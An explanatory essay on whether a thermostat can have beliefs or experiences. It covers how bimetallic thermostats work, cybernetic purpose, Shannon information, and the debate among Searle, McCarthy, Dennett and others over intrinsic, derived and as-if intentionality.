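# Can a thermostat have experiences? Designed devices, as-if intentionality and intrinsic information

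## What a thermostat does, and what is being asked about it

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, an oven or an engine and turns heating or cooling on and off to keep the temperature near a chosen level. The Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel made one of the earliest recorded thermostats in England around 1620, to keep a chicken incubator warm. In the 1830s the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure designed a type that uses a bending strip of metal, and many wall thermostats are still based on his design.

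The thermostat interests philosophers of mind because it is nearly the simplest thing that takes something in from its surroundings and acts on it. The computer scientist John McCarthy claimed that thermostats have beliefs, and the philosopher David Chalmers has asked what it might be like to be one. Many people's first reaction is that both suggestions are silly, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them, partly because words like "senses" and "registers" can mean several things. The mechanism is well understood, so this section starts there.

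### The strip, the contact and the furnace

The sensing part is a bimetallic strip, made of two thin strips of different metals bonded face to face. Both metals lengthen as they warm, but one lengthens more. Because they are bonded, the strip bends, with the metal that lengthens more on the outside of the curve. When the strip cools, it bends the other way. In a common household model, the strip forms a coil. Its inner end is attached to a post that the setting lever turns, and its free outer end carries an electrical contact.

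Suppose the thermostat controls only a gas furnace. As the room cools, the free end of the coil moves slowly towards a fixed metal screw. When the two touch, they complete a circuit, a valve opens and the furnace runs. As the room warms, the coil bends back, the contact opens and the furnace stops. Moving the lever rotates the whole coil, which changes the temperature at which the free end meets the screw.

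Most designs add a small magnet beside the screw. The magnet pulls the contact shut and holds it there until the strip has warmed enough to pull it loose, so the furnace stops at a higher temperature than it started at. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. Without it, the contact would open and close repeatedly around a single temperature, starting and stopping the furnace every few moments.

A thermostat can also control both heating and cooling. The free end moves between two fixed contacts, one for the furnace and one for the air conditioner, and touches neither in the middle. Suppose heating starts at 19°C and stops at 20°C, while cooling starts at 25°C and stops at 24°C. In the evening the room is at 22°C and nothing runs. Overnight it cools through 20°C and 19.5°C, and still nothing runs. At 19°C the heating contact closes. The room warms back through 19.5°C with the furnace on, and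 at 20°C the contact opens. The next afternoon the sun heats the room to 25°C, and the air conditioner runs until the room cools to 24°C.

So the device has three states: heating, cooling and doing nothing. At 19.5°C it was doing nothing when the temperature was falling and heating when it was rising. Its state therefore depends on both the current temperature and which threshold the room crossed last, which gives it a kind of memory, though a very small one.

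Radiators stay hot after a furnace stops, so a room tends to overshoot the temperature its owner wanted. Many thermostats therefore contain an "anticipator", a wire that slightly warms the strip while the furnace is running. The strip gets hotter than the room, so the contact opens a little early and the room ends up closer to the desired temperature.

### Purpose and feedback

Control devices entered philosophy through wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked with Julian Bigelow on a predictor for anti-aircraft fire, which was meant to calculate from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this project led to a short essay that the two wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Pickering regards the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication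 in animals and machines.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose respectable again. They considered only a thing's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure, and defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They did not think that every machine qualifies. A roulette wheel is designed for purposelessness. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement heads towards no final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as readily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify, because signals from the target correct its course as it runs. In this process, called negative feedback, the remaining distance to the goal controls what the device does next. They called behaviour "teleological" if it was controlled in this way, and dropped the older idea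 of a cause that comes later than its effect.

In *Cybernetics*, published five years after the 1943 essay, Wiener uses the thermostat as an ordinary example of a feedback chain with no human link. The earlier essay does not mention thermostats. He contrasts the thermostat with a railway signal tower, where a signalman has to read the indicators that show whether the switches moved. He also notes that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently, and compares these swings to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, who cannot bring a glass of water to his lips without spilling it.

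Whether a thermostat has a purpose in the 1943 sense depends on where one draws its boundary. Rosenblueth and colleagues allow only "active" behaviour to be purposeful, meaning behaviour in which the object itself supplies the energy of the output. An object that merely controls energy outside itself, like a soaring bird, is passive. On a strict reading, the box on the wall is passive because the heat comes from the furnace, and only the box and furnace together have a purpose.

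The phrase "may be interpreted" raises a deeper problem. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase is vague, and insists that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It also calls the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful. Yet its final, tightened definition still refers to the end state "interpreted as the purpose", without saying whose interpretation that is or whether the machine would have a goal without it. In any case, this notion of purpose is so undemanding that a furnace with a thermostat can satisfy it whether or not anything in the system deserves to be called a thought or a feeling.

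### How much information, and about what

Wiener wrote of the information that a feedback chain returns to its control centre, and the word has caused a good deal of trouble since. The usual technical sense comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message simply as one item selected from a set of possible ones, and measured the uncertainty that the selection removes. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the measure is

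$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

Applying this to a thermostat requires counting its states, which takes care because its metal strip can take up indefinitely many positions. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) counts states by their effects, following the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. In Chalmers's example, a light switch can sit at any angle but has only two states as far as the light is concerned, because the light is either on or off. Likewise, all the strip positions that leave both contacts open count as one state, because they have the same effect on the furnace and the air conditioner. The count depends on the causal pathway. If a needle and dial were attached to the same strip, the strip would have a continuum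 of states along the pathway to the needle.

Along the pathway to the machinery there are three. If they are equally likely, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and that is the most that three states can give. Suppose instead that over a year the device does nothing half the time, heats for a third of it and cools for a sixth. Then

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1.585) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2.585) \approx 1.46 \text{ bits.}$$

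Shannon used these same fractions to illustrate a property he wanted any such measure to have, that breaking a choice into stages should leave the total unchanged. Learning whether the thermostat is running anything at all gives one bit. Half the time it is, and learning whether it is heating or cooling then gives about 0.92 bits. One plus half of 0.92 is again 1.46. If the contact rusts into place, so that the state is certain, H falls to zero. All these figures are for a single look by someone who has not checked recently, since anyone who checked a minute ago will learn much less from checking again.

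Shannon's measure of information has no bearing on meaning. He wrote on his first page that the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In his part of *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver lets one position of a relay stand for the whole King James Bible and the other for the word "Yes". The relay still handles one bit, because the measure depends on how many choices there were, not on what was chosen.

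The same holds for the thermostat. We could replace its strip with a die, so that the box heats on a one or two, cools on a three or four, and does nothing on a five or six. Each throw would yield log₂ 3 bits, the thermostat's maximum, but the result would have nothing to do with temperature.

Shannon's mathematics can tell the two boxes apart. Knowing the room temperature removes nearly all uncertainty about the thermostat's state (some remains between 19°C and 20°C, and between 24°C and 25°C), but none about the die's. This is a measure of correlation, though, and correlation is symmetric. Learning the state reduces uncertainty about the temperature by exactly as much as learning the temperature reduces uncertainty about the state. Being about something is not symmetric, since a weather report is about the rain without the rain being about the report.

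Semantic information is information about something, the kind that can be put into a sentence. If the thermostat's "heat" state carries any, the sentence would be something like "the room has dropped to 19 degrees and has not yet got back to 20". The number 1.58 does not show whether the state carries that information or people supply it when they look at the device.

### Aboutness and experience

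Philosophers call this property of being about something "intentionality", a term that has no special connection with intending to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains it as the power of minds and mental states to represent things or stand for them, and credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into modern philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. A belief that it is snowing is about the weather. The sentence "it is snowing" and a drawing of the snow are also about the weather, though people made them to convey what they had in mind.

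Something similar seems to occur in nature without any help from people, as when clouds mean rain or smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, describes the hope behind causal theories of content that simple regularities like these might underpin the aboutness of thoughts. He adds that such theories have had great difficulty with misrepresentation, and a thermostat shows why. If a lamp is placed just below it on a winter night, the strip warms, the contact stays open, and the house sits at 15°C with the furnace off. The strip bent exactly as it always does at that temperature, so the thermostat made a mistake only if its state is about the room rather than the strip, and something would have to make it about the room. The anticipator makes the question harder, because there the designers heat the strip above room temperature on purpose, and nobody regards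 the result as an error.

The standard way of identifying experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel 1974) proposed that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is "something it is like" to be that organism, for the organism itself. A scientist might learn everything about how a bat finds its way by echoes and still have no idea what this is like for the bat. Other writers call experience in this sense "phenomenal consciousness". Nagel wrote about organisms, and he remarked that people gradually lose their faith in experience as they go down the tree of life. But nothing in the phrase "something it is like" restricts it to living things, so later writers have been able to ask whether there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

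Nagel also held that experience could not be explained in terms of functions or intentional states, because one could ascribe all such states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. If he is right, showing that a thermostat's states are about the temperature would not settle whether it feels anything.

Whether the device carries information, whether its states are about temperature and whether it has experience are three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The box with the die carries information in Shannon's sense but is not about anything. A road map is about a stretch of country but presumably has no experience of it. Whether there can be experience that is about nothing is more contentious. The usual example is a vague unease with no object, though some philosophers hold that even moods are about something.

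McCarthy's claim concerns aboutness, since a belief is always about something, and he could be right even if there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Chalmers's question concerns experience. The notion of information he builds on, adapted from Shannon's, has no semantic content, so a thermostat could have the experiences he has in mind without believing anything.

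## Searle: intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. According to a passage by Searle reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answered that it had three: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is just right. These beliefs match one for one the three states of a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. Searle admired McCarthy's courage but thought the claim was plainly false. In 1980 he relied mostly on what everyone supposedly knows about thermostats, and he didn't present a worked-out argument until 1992.

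### The hunk of metal on the wall

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right computer program is not enough for having a mind. He imagined a man in a room who follows English rules for matching one string of Chinese characters with another, so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle thought that by this standard far too many things would count as understanding. A stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, and one can describe it as running a program, but nobody wants to say that it understands anything. A science of the mind has to distinguish mental systems from non-mental ones, and Searle thought McCarthy's remark about thermostats showed that his opponents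 could not.

Searle asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. A real belief has propositional content, which is something a clause can state, such as that the room is cold. It has conditions of satisfaction, which are the way the world must be for the belief to be true. It also has a direction of fit, meaning that it is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Real beliefs can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat "is not a candidate".

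The thermostat fails some parts of this test worse than others. One can say which temperatures make a closed heating contact appropriate, and that looks something like a condition of satisfaction. Direction of fit is more of a problem. The closed contact goes with a cold room and also starts the furnace, so it resembles a wish for warmth as much as a belief about the cold, and nothing in the device separates the two. Strength of belief has no counterpart. The strip bends further in a hotter room, but the extra bend corresponds to more heat, not to more confidence that the room is hot. The last items on the list seem to go beyond what belief requires, since someone can think that a dog believes its bowl is full without thinking that the dog could believe this superstitiously.

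Searle wrote that he would assert, without argument, that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is false. This is reasonable if that fact is more certain than any theory could be, but it gives McCarthy no reason to change his mind.

McCarthy had drafted a reply by April 1980, some months before Searle's article appeared in print. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that he credited all machinery with beliefs, and he rejected the telephones and light switches that Searle had added to the list of supposed believers. He would ascribe beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, and he thought thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, one might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the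 furnace. Because the child already understands fooling and thinking, the child can now predict what the device will do. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which the number system includes even though nobody would need it just to deal with collections that small.

Searle could accept nearly all of this. He didn't dispute that it is useful to talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs, but he denied that the usefulness makes the talk literally true.

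In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Searle's choice of words. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man together with "bits of paper" could understand Chinese, and Dennett thought the phrase made a vast system sound trivial. Wholes can do things that none of their parts can, and it would be foolish to look for the part of a person that enjoys pizza. The same complaint applies to "hunk of metal". If anything believes that the room is cold, the whole heating system is a better candidate than a piece of metal. Searle answered that he accepted that wholes can have properties their parts lack. He wanted to know how the whole could attach any meaning to its symbols, and making it bigger does not explain that. On his view, connecting a thermostat to a furnace adds no meaning to the system.

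### Thirst in a person, a sentence and a lawn

Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, set out the distinction he had been relying on. Suppose someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". If this is true, the speaker consciously feels thirsty, and the feeling is about something because it involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original intentionality.

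It is literally true that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". But the sentence could have meant something else, or nothing, if French speakers had used it differently. It gets its meaning from people who have thirst and other mental states of their own and use the words to express them. Searle calls this derived intentionality. Maps and portraits have it too, and he insists that it is real, since a map of California really does represent California.

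People also say that a lawn is thirsty when nobody has watered it for a week. They would be thirsty in its situation, so they describe the lawn as if it were thirsty too. This is as-if intentionality, which Searle warns is not a kind of intentionality. The lawn has no thirst, not even a weak or primitive sort, and the term means only that people find it convenient to talk as though it did.

Searle used "intrinsic" to mean real intentionality, as opposed to something that merely resembles it or that gets its meaning from somebody else. The word caused misunderstandings that he tried to clear up. People often contrast it with "relational", as when they say that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth, and Searle did not intend that contrast. He also saw nothing mysterious in intrinsic intentionality. His examples included a strong desire for a cold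 beer, and he regarded such states as part of the biology of humans and certain other animals.

Searle considers as-if and derived intentionality very different, and a thermostat gives examples of both. But the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher of mind Paul Churchland, in his 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books, wrote of the merely "as if" or "derivative" intentionality of thermostats, sunflowers and computers, as though the terms meant the same thing.

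### The dial and the contact

The number 20 on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality. It is about a temperature, much as the French sentence is about thirst, because the manufacturer printed it to stand for 20°C and people read it that way. A model for the American market might have 68 in the same place, and its strip would bend exactly as before. If the printer puts the numbers in the wrong places, the dial is wrong because its makers and users take the numbers to represent particular temperatures.

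"The thermostat perceives that the room is cold" ascribes only as-if intentionality, like "the lawn is thirsty". Searle himself says that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture. He considers these metaphors harmless and expects the words to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors die, as has arguably happened with a computer's "memory". "The thermostat perceives the cold" might then become literally true, but in a new sense of "perceives" that would not imply that anything mental was going on.

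The electrical contact is harder to classify, and Searle does not discuss it. Heating engineers speak of a closed contact as a "call for heat", and they design it to close when the room is cold. If a manufacturer can make a printed number stand for a temperature, an engineer can presumably make a closed circuit stand for a demand for heat. The contact would then have derived intentionality. But that would not mean that the thermostat wants heat or believes that the room is cold, just as a red traffic light means "stop" without wanting anyone to stop. Searle's distinction applies to the different things that people say about an object, so the same closed contact can have a meaning that people gave it and also lead them to speak as if the thermostat wanted heat.

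This suggests that, in the case of the lamp placed below a thermostat on a winter night, Searle would say the strip made no mistake and something went wrong only relative to what the owner wanted the device for. Searle treats functions as observer-relative, which means they exist only because people use or regard things in certain ways. A bathtub would keep its mass if everyone died, but it is a bathtub only because people use it as one. He takes the same view of the information in a machine.

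Searle extends this view to living things. The heart pumps blood, but in his view pumping is its function only because people attach importance to that effect and not to others, such as the noise it makes. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, thought this was a serious drawback. On Searle's account, he wrote, an aeroplane's wings are really for flying and an eagle's wings are not, because only the aeroplane had designers who could say what its wings were for. By the same reasoning, a thermostat would really be for controlling temperature, while the mechanisms that keep a mammal's body warm would not. Searle could answer that neither purpose is intrinsic, and that the only difference is that someone assigned the thermostat its purpose. Even so, many biologists would not expect the purpose of sweating to depend on anyone's point of view.

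### Falling stones and the clever gut

Searle thought these distinctions were obvious, but he had met people who denied them. He quoted a pharmacology journal article that called the digestive tract "a highly intelligent organ", praised its decision making and mentioned the name "gut brain". He did not believe anyone could seriously think the gut's decisions are the same sort of thing as a person's.

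This example rests on a general argument. Everything in nature follows laws and so behaves with some regularity, which means we can describe anything as if it were following a rule or trying to achieve something. We can say that a dropped stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows the rule s = ½gt² as it falls, or that water running downhill ingeniously seeks the line of least resistance. If real and as-if intentionality were the same, these descriptions would be as true as any description of a person's wants, and everything in the universe would be mental. Searle thinks this is absurd and concludes that the two must differ.

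The argument works well against anyone who thinks that a thing has a mind whenever one can describe it in mental terms. It shows that there must be a line somewhere between people and stones, but not which side the thermostat is on. Thermostats also differ from stones in ways that might matter. A stone that lands on a ledge stays there and moves no closer to the centre of the earth, whereas a thermostat keeps the furnace running for longer if someone opens a window in January. By the feedback test that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed, the furnace and thermostat together have a goal and the stone does not. One could draw the line there and agree with Searle about stones and rivers but with McCarthy about thermostats.

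McCarthy's standard also excludes the stone, because saying that it wants to fall adds nothing once someone has the formula for falling bodies. Dennett says in his review that he had written and rebutted a version of Searle's argument a dozen years earlier, and he wonders whether Searle had forgotten.

Searle admits that he is not sure how to classify marginal cases such as fleas and grasshoppers, and he fairly points out that a distinction can be sound even if some cases are hard to place. But if he cannot classify a flea by the distinction alone, he cannot classify a thermostat that way either. He needs a further test, and he uses consciousness.

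### The connection principle

In 1979 Searle wrote that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, though he did not know how to demonstrate it. He tried to do so in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, where he argues that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. He calls this conclusion the connection principle.

Searle starts from the fact that people have beliefs they are not thinking about. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and Searle takes this to be literally true of him. The man's nerve fibres also have insulating sheaths of myelin, and we can suppose that these too are essential to his mental life. Searle wants to know why the belief is a mental state and the myelin is not, when neither is conscious.

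Searle's answer depends on what he calls aspectual shape. People always think of a thing under some aspects and not others. A man may want water without wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O, perhaps because he has never heard of hydrogen. The aspect partly determines which desire he has, and it has to matter from his own point of view.

An observer cannot tell from the man's behaviour whether he wants the stuff as water or as H₂O, because every search for water is also a search for H₂O. Asking him does not help, since the observer would first have to know what he means by "water" and "H₂O". Searle adds that no collection of facts about neurons, described in neural terms, amounts to a fact about aspects. Even with a perfect brain scanner, the observer would need some law connecting patterns of firing with desires to infer that the man wanted water.

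The sleeper's belief about Denver must have an aspectual shape, but while he is fully unconscious, the only thing happening in his head is the activity of neurons. Searle concludes that the belief consists in the brain's capacity to cause a conscious thought with that shape. He compares this with calling a substance poison, which describes its chemistry by what it can do to someone. Injury or repression may block the capacity, but a state that lacks it even in principle is not a mental state at all.

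A thermostat's bent strip might represent the room as being at 19°C, as too cold for the owner, or as full of air molecules with a certain average energy. It might represent only the strip's own temperature. The device behaves the same way on every reading. To decide between such readings for a person, Searle would appeal to what the person could consciously think. He assumes that a thermostat has no conscious thoughts, so there is no fact about which reading is correct, and hence no aspectual shape and no intentionality.

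Searle considers people whose brains contain exactly the pattern that goes with wanting water in everyone else, and who look for water but can never become conscious of the desire. These people seem to have an intentional state that is cut off from consciousness. He replies that the pattern counts as a desire for water only because it can cause the conscious desire, and that in these people something blocks it. The desire could then become conscious "in principle" only in a very loose sense, since by hypothesis there is nothing wrong with them. The reply would not help the thermostat in any case, because no bimetallic strip is known to cause a conscious desire for warmth under any conditions.

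The philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection, asking Searle why there could not be a zombie, a being with beliefs and desires but no consciousness. Searle answers with an argument from W. V. Quine, who held that a speaker's behaviour does not settle whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life history of a rabbit", and that there is no further fact to discover. Searle thinks this is true of zombies but not of people. One could program a zombie to announce that it wanted water but not H₂O, but this would still leave open what it meant by those words.

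The weakest step in Searle's argument seems to be the one about neurons. A description of neurons leaves out aspects, but the neurons may still determine them, just as molecules make water liquid even though a description of individual molecules leaves out liquidity. Searle himself grants that the facts about the brain are causally sufficient for the mental facts. Dennett objects that, as far as he can see, aspectual shape is what other theorists call the description under which someone is conscious of a thing, and Searle has given no good reason to rule out unconscious descriptions. If Dennett is right, a machine might represent water in two different ways without any consciousness. But a simple thermostat has only one way of responding to a given temperature, so it could not do this, and the case for its having intrinsic intentionality would be little stronger even if the connection principle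 were false.

Other critics doubted that the principle was worth arguing about. The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, pointed out that Searle allows only neurons and conscious experience into his account. It follows trivially that there are no unconscious mental rules in between, but Hobbs found no justification for the restriction. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether the processes they study count as mental. Calling the processes "functional" instead would not satisfy Searle, who replies that functions are observer-relative too.

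Dennett's most awkward example for Searle is a spider. Suppose biologists find it natural to say that one state of its nervous system represents where the fly is and another represents the best route to it. Searle thinks this is literally true only if the spider is conscious. He holds that consciousness can vary in degree, but that a creature either has some or has none. The biologists would therefore be either right or seriously mistaken, and Dennett asks how they could tell which. Dennett thinks that simple, half-way cases of representation can build up into full representation, while Searle thinks that no amount of as-if intentionality adds up to real intentionality. McCarthy's comparison with 0 and 1 fits Dennett's view, with the thermostat at the very bottom of the scale.

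The book offers a partial answer. Searle expects that neuroscientists will one day identify the causes of consciousness in humans and can then look for them in other animals, on the principle that the same causes have the same effects. This is a sensible way to study spiders. But Dennett was not satisfied. When the two argued again in the same magazine some years later, he complained that Searle's only response to the review was an essay published there.

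### What this leaves open about experience

As Churchland accurately summarizes it, Searle's reasoning is that thermostats have no conscious states, so their internal states must lack intrinsic intentionality. Searle assumes from the start that the device is not conscious, so it would be circular for him to use its lack of intentionality as evidence that it feels nothing.

Even if Searle had independent proof that thermostats lack intentionality, it would not follow that they lack experiences. According to his connection principle, a state that is about something must be one that could be conscious. The principle does not imply that every conscious state is about something, and Searle denies that every conscious state is. He holds that a pain is conscious but represents nothing beyond itself. So a thermostat might have a faint sensation that was about nothing, and everything he says about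 as-if talk would still be true.

Searle is quite confident that his table, his computer and his fountain pen are unconscious, but he writes that neither he nor anyone else can prove it. His method of looking for the same causes can give good reason to think that a cat sees colours, because a cat's visual system resembles a human one. But it does not show that consciousness has no other causes, so a thermostat's lack of neurons does not prove that it is unconscious. Searle also argues from the causal powers of brains, but that argument too depends on which powers turn out to matter.

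Searle does not think that behaviour could settle the question either. In the 1982 exchange, Dennett found it hard to believe that two systems could control a body in exactly the same way if only one of them had a mind. Searle answered in The New York Review of Books that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different internal principles. Similarly, a night porter with a thermometer and a switch could keep a building as warm as a thermostat does. The porter feels the cold and knows what the switch is for, but we cannot infer from this what goes on in the thermostat.

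Churchland's main objection is to Searle's claim that conscious states cannot be reduced to objective features of the brain because they are subjective. Churchland takes this to mean that John knows his mental states by introspection but does not know his brain states that way, and argues that it does not follow that they are different states. John may know that aspirin is a painkiller without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid is, although they are the same substance. Searle had said that his point was about what exists, not about how anyone knows it. Churchland replies that Searle has then assumed what he needed to prove. William Dowling, a reader, wrote to the magazine in Searle's defence, arguing that physics may explain heat completely and still leave John's sensation of heat unexplained.

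Churchland also uses Searle's favourite comparison against him. In 1982 Searle had said that the brain causes mental states as molecules cause the liquidity of water. Churchland answers that in every such case the large-scale property consists in what the small parts are doing. The solidity of ice, for example, consists in the bonds between its molecules. If consciousness is like that, it consists in some kind of physical activity, and people could find out whether a thermostat has it by learning what that activity is and examining the device. Their confidence about hunks of metal would be weak evidence.

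## McCarthy and Dennett: a thermostat's beliefs

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) set out rules for crediting machines with beliefs a year before Searle's article came out, and its first example was the thermostat. McCarthy says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful, he says, when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought the thermostat met the first condition but admitted that it barely met the second, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He defended the ascription partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy, and partly because a very simple case shows more clearly what the ascription involves.

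McCarthy also considered mental qualities one at a time. He wrote that machines have "rather varied little minds", and he declined to answer anyone who said that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also does something else. Searle's complaint that a thermostat's beliefs cannot be nervous or superstitious is an objection of this kind.

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat controls only heating. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it the three beliefs he listed for Searle (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, when the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace.

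The thermostat has no other beliefs. It has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes anything. It does not even have an opinion about whether the heat is on, because it sends messages only at the two extremes, and something in the furnace must keep track of which message came last. In a household model, the magnet beside the contact does this job. That thermostat has only two states that affect the furnace, so it would probably be better to ascribe two beliefs to it than three.

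McCarthy saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". The words are those of the person describing the device, and he did not assume that the device contains anything like a sentence. He also did not think complexity was the deciding factor. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to one.

McCarthy found such talk of some use in his own house, which had thermostats upstairs and downstairs and a furnace thermostat that controlled the temperature of the hot water. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the room was cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Describing the possible faults in terms of what a device "believed"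 or "tried" to do helps show a plumber where to look, though a plumber could list the same faults without those words.

McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, cited the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and leave the bed too cold. He conceded that most people don't need the word "think" to understand the warning, but he thought the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some people.

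### Two ways of defining belief

A way of talking can be helpful without being true, as Searle kept saying, so McCarthy needed to explain what makes an ascription correct. He thought mental terms had resisted definition because philosophers used too few kinds of definition, and he proposed two more.

One he called definition relative to an approximate theory. Some concepts make sense only within a theory that describes the world roughly and leaves most of it out. Suppose a ski instructor says that a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and a second instructor blames the way he distributed his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can settle it because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate quantities, so that one can change while the other stays fixed. McCarthy gives a small mathematical model of this. Let

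$$u = f(x, y, z), \quad f(1,1,1) = 3, \quad f(2,1,1) = 5.$$

If x, y and z are all 1, then u is 3, and within the theory it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5. Outside the theory, someone could object that whatever changed x would have changed y as well.

The same applies to claims about what a thermostat would have done. "If it had believed the room was too cold, it would have sent for heat" is true in a theory that treats the belief, the goal and the wiring as separate parts. In a complete physical description, nothing corresponds to changing the belief alone. A draught, a broken window or an ice cube might have made the strip colder, but each would have had other effects too.

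McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He wants to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help whoever repairs it. His excuse is that people are entitled to describe the device as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts.

McCarthy's other method is the second-order structural definition. If we know how a machine works, we can list its beliefs. McCarthy writes B(s, p) to mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in the state s. For the thermostat, the list has three entries. But a list for one machine does not explain why those are the right beliefs to ascribe to it, and McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula of this kind for all machines in all surroundings. So he looked for a way to judge the lists. He writes β(W, M, B) to mean that B is a good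 notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. "Good" means that the beliefs agree with our ideas of what M would believe, whether or not they are true.

His criteria are deliberately loose:

- The machine should believe the more obvious consequences of its beliefs.
- Its beliefs should be as consistent as possible and should not change too quickly. New ones should come from old ones, from messages or from observation.
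- It should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless it has some reason to lie.
- If two lists explain its behaviour equally well and one contains the other, the shorter is better.

He adds that we may sometimes want to ascribe beliefs about its own beliefs, which the thermostat does not need.

The three-entry list does reasonably well against the criteria. The thermostat never holds two of its beliefs at once, so it cannot contradict itself. McCarthy instead argues that the beliefs are independent of one another, which is odd, since a room that is too hot cannot also be too cold. The beliefs come from observation, and the messages to the furnace serve the goal. The device does no reasoning and sends only commands, so the criteria about consequences and assertions don't apply. If someone added the belief that Wellington won at Waterloo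 to every state, the longer list would explain nothing more, so we should drop the addition.

A rival list of the same length is a harder case. It replaces "the room" with "the metal strip" in all three beliefs and in the goal, and it seems to meet the criteria just as well. But if a lamp warms the strip on a winter night, the thermostat is mistaken according to the old list and correct according to the new one. McCarthy says that a machine believes something only if every reasonably good list includes it, and these two lists have no beliefs in common.

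To choose between lists of beliefs, McCarthy prefers one that fits a whole family of machines, and he points out that the beliefs of thermostats vary less than the mechanisms they use to measure temperature. Some thermostats have no metal strip, so beliefs about the room fit more thermostats than beliefs about the strip. But all thermostats have a sensor, so this test doesn't favor the room over the sensor. The best reason for preferring the room seems to be that people buy thermostats to heat rooms, and Searle would take that as evidence that the aboutness comes from the people.

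McCarthy expected such ties to be rare. He compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher, where someone guesses the system and knows the guess is right when a sensible message comes out. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up except for very short messages. A thermostat is like a very short message, so more than one set of beliefs could fit it.

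### Dennett's three stances

McCarthy said that Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own, though he thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much. In McCarthy's view, those programs had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. Dennett in turn borrowed McCarthy's comparison with ciphers.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works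 out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them.

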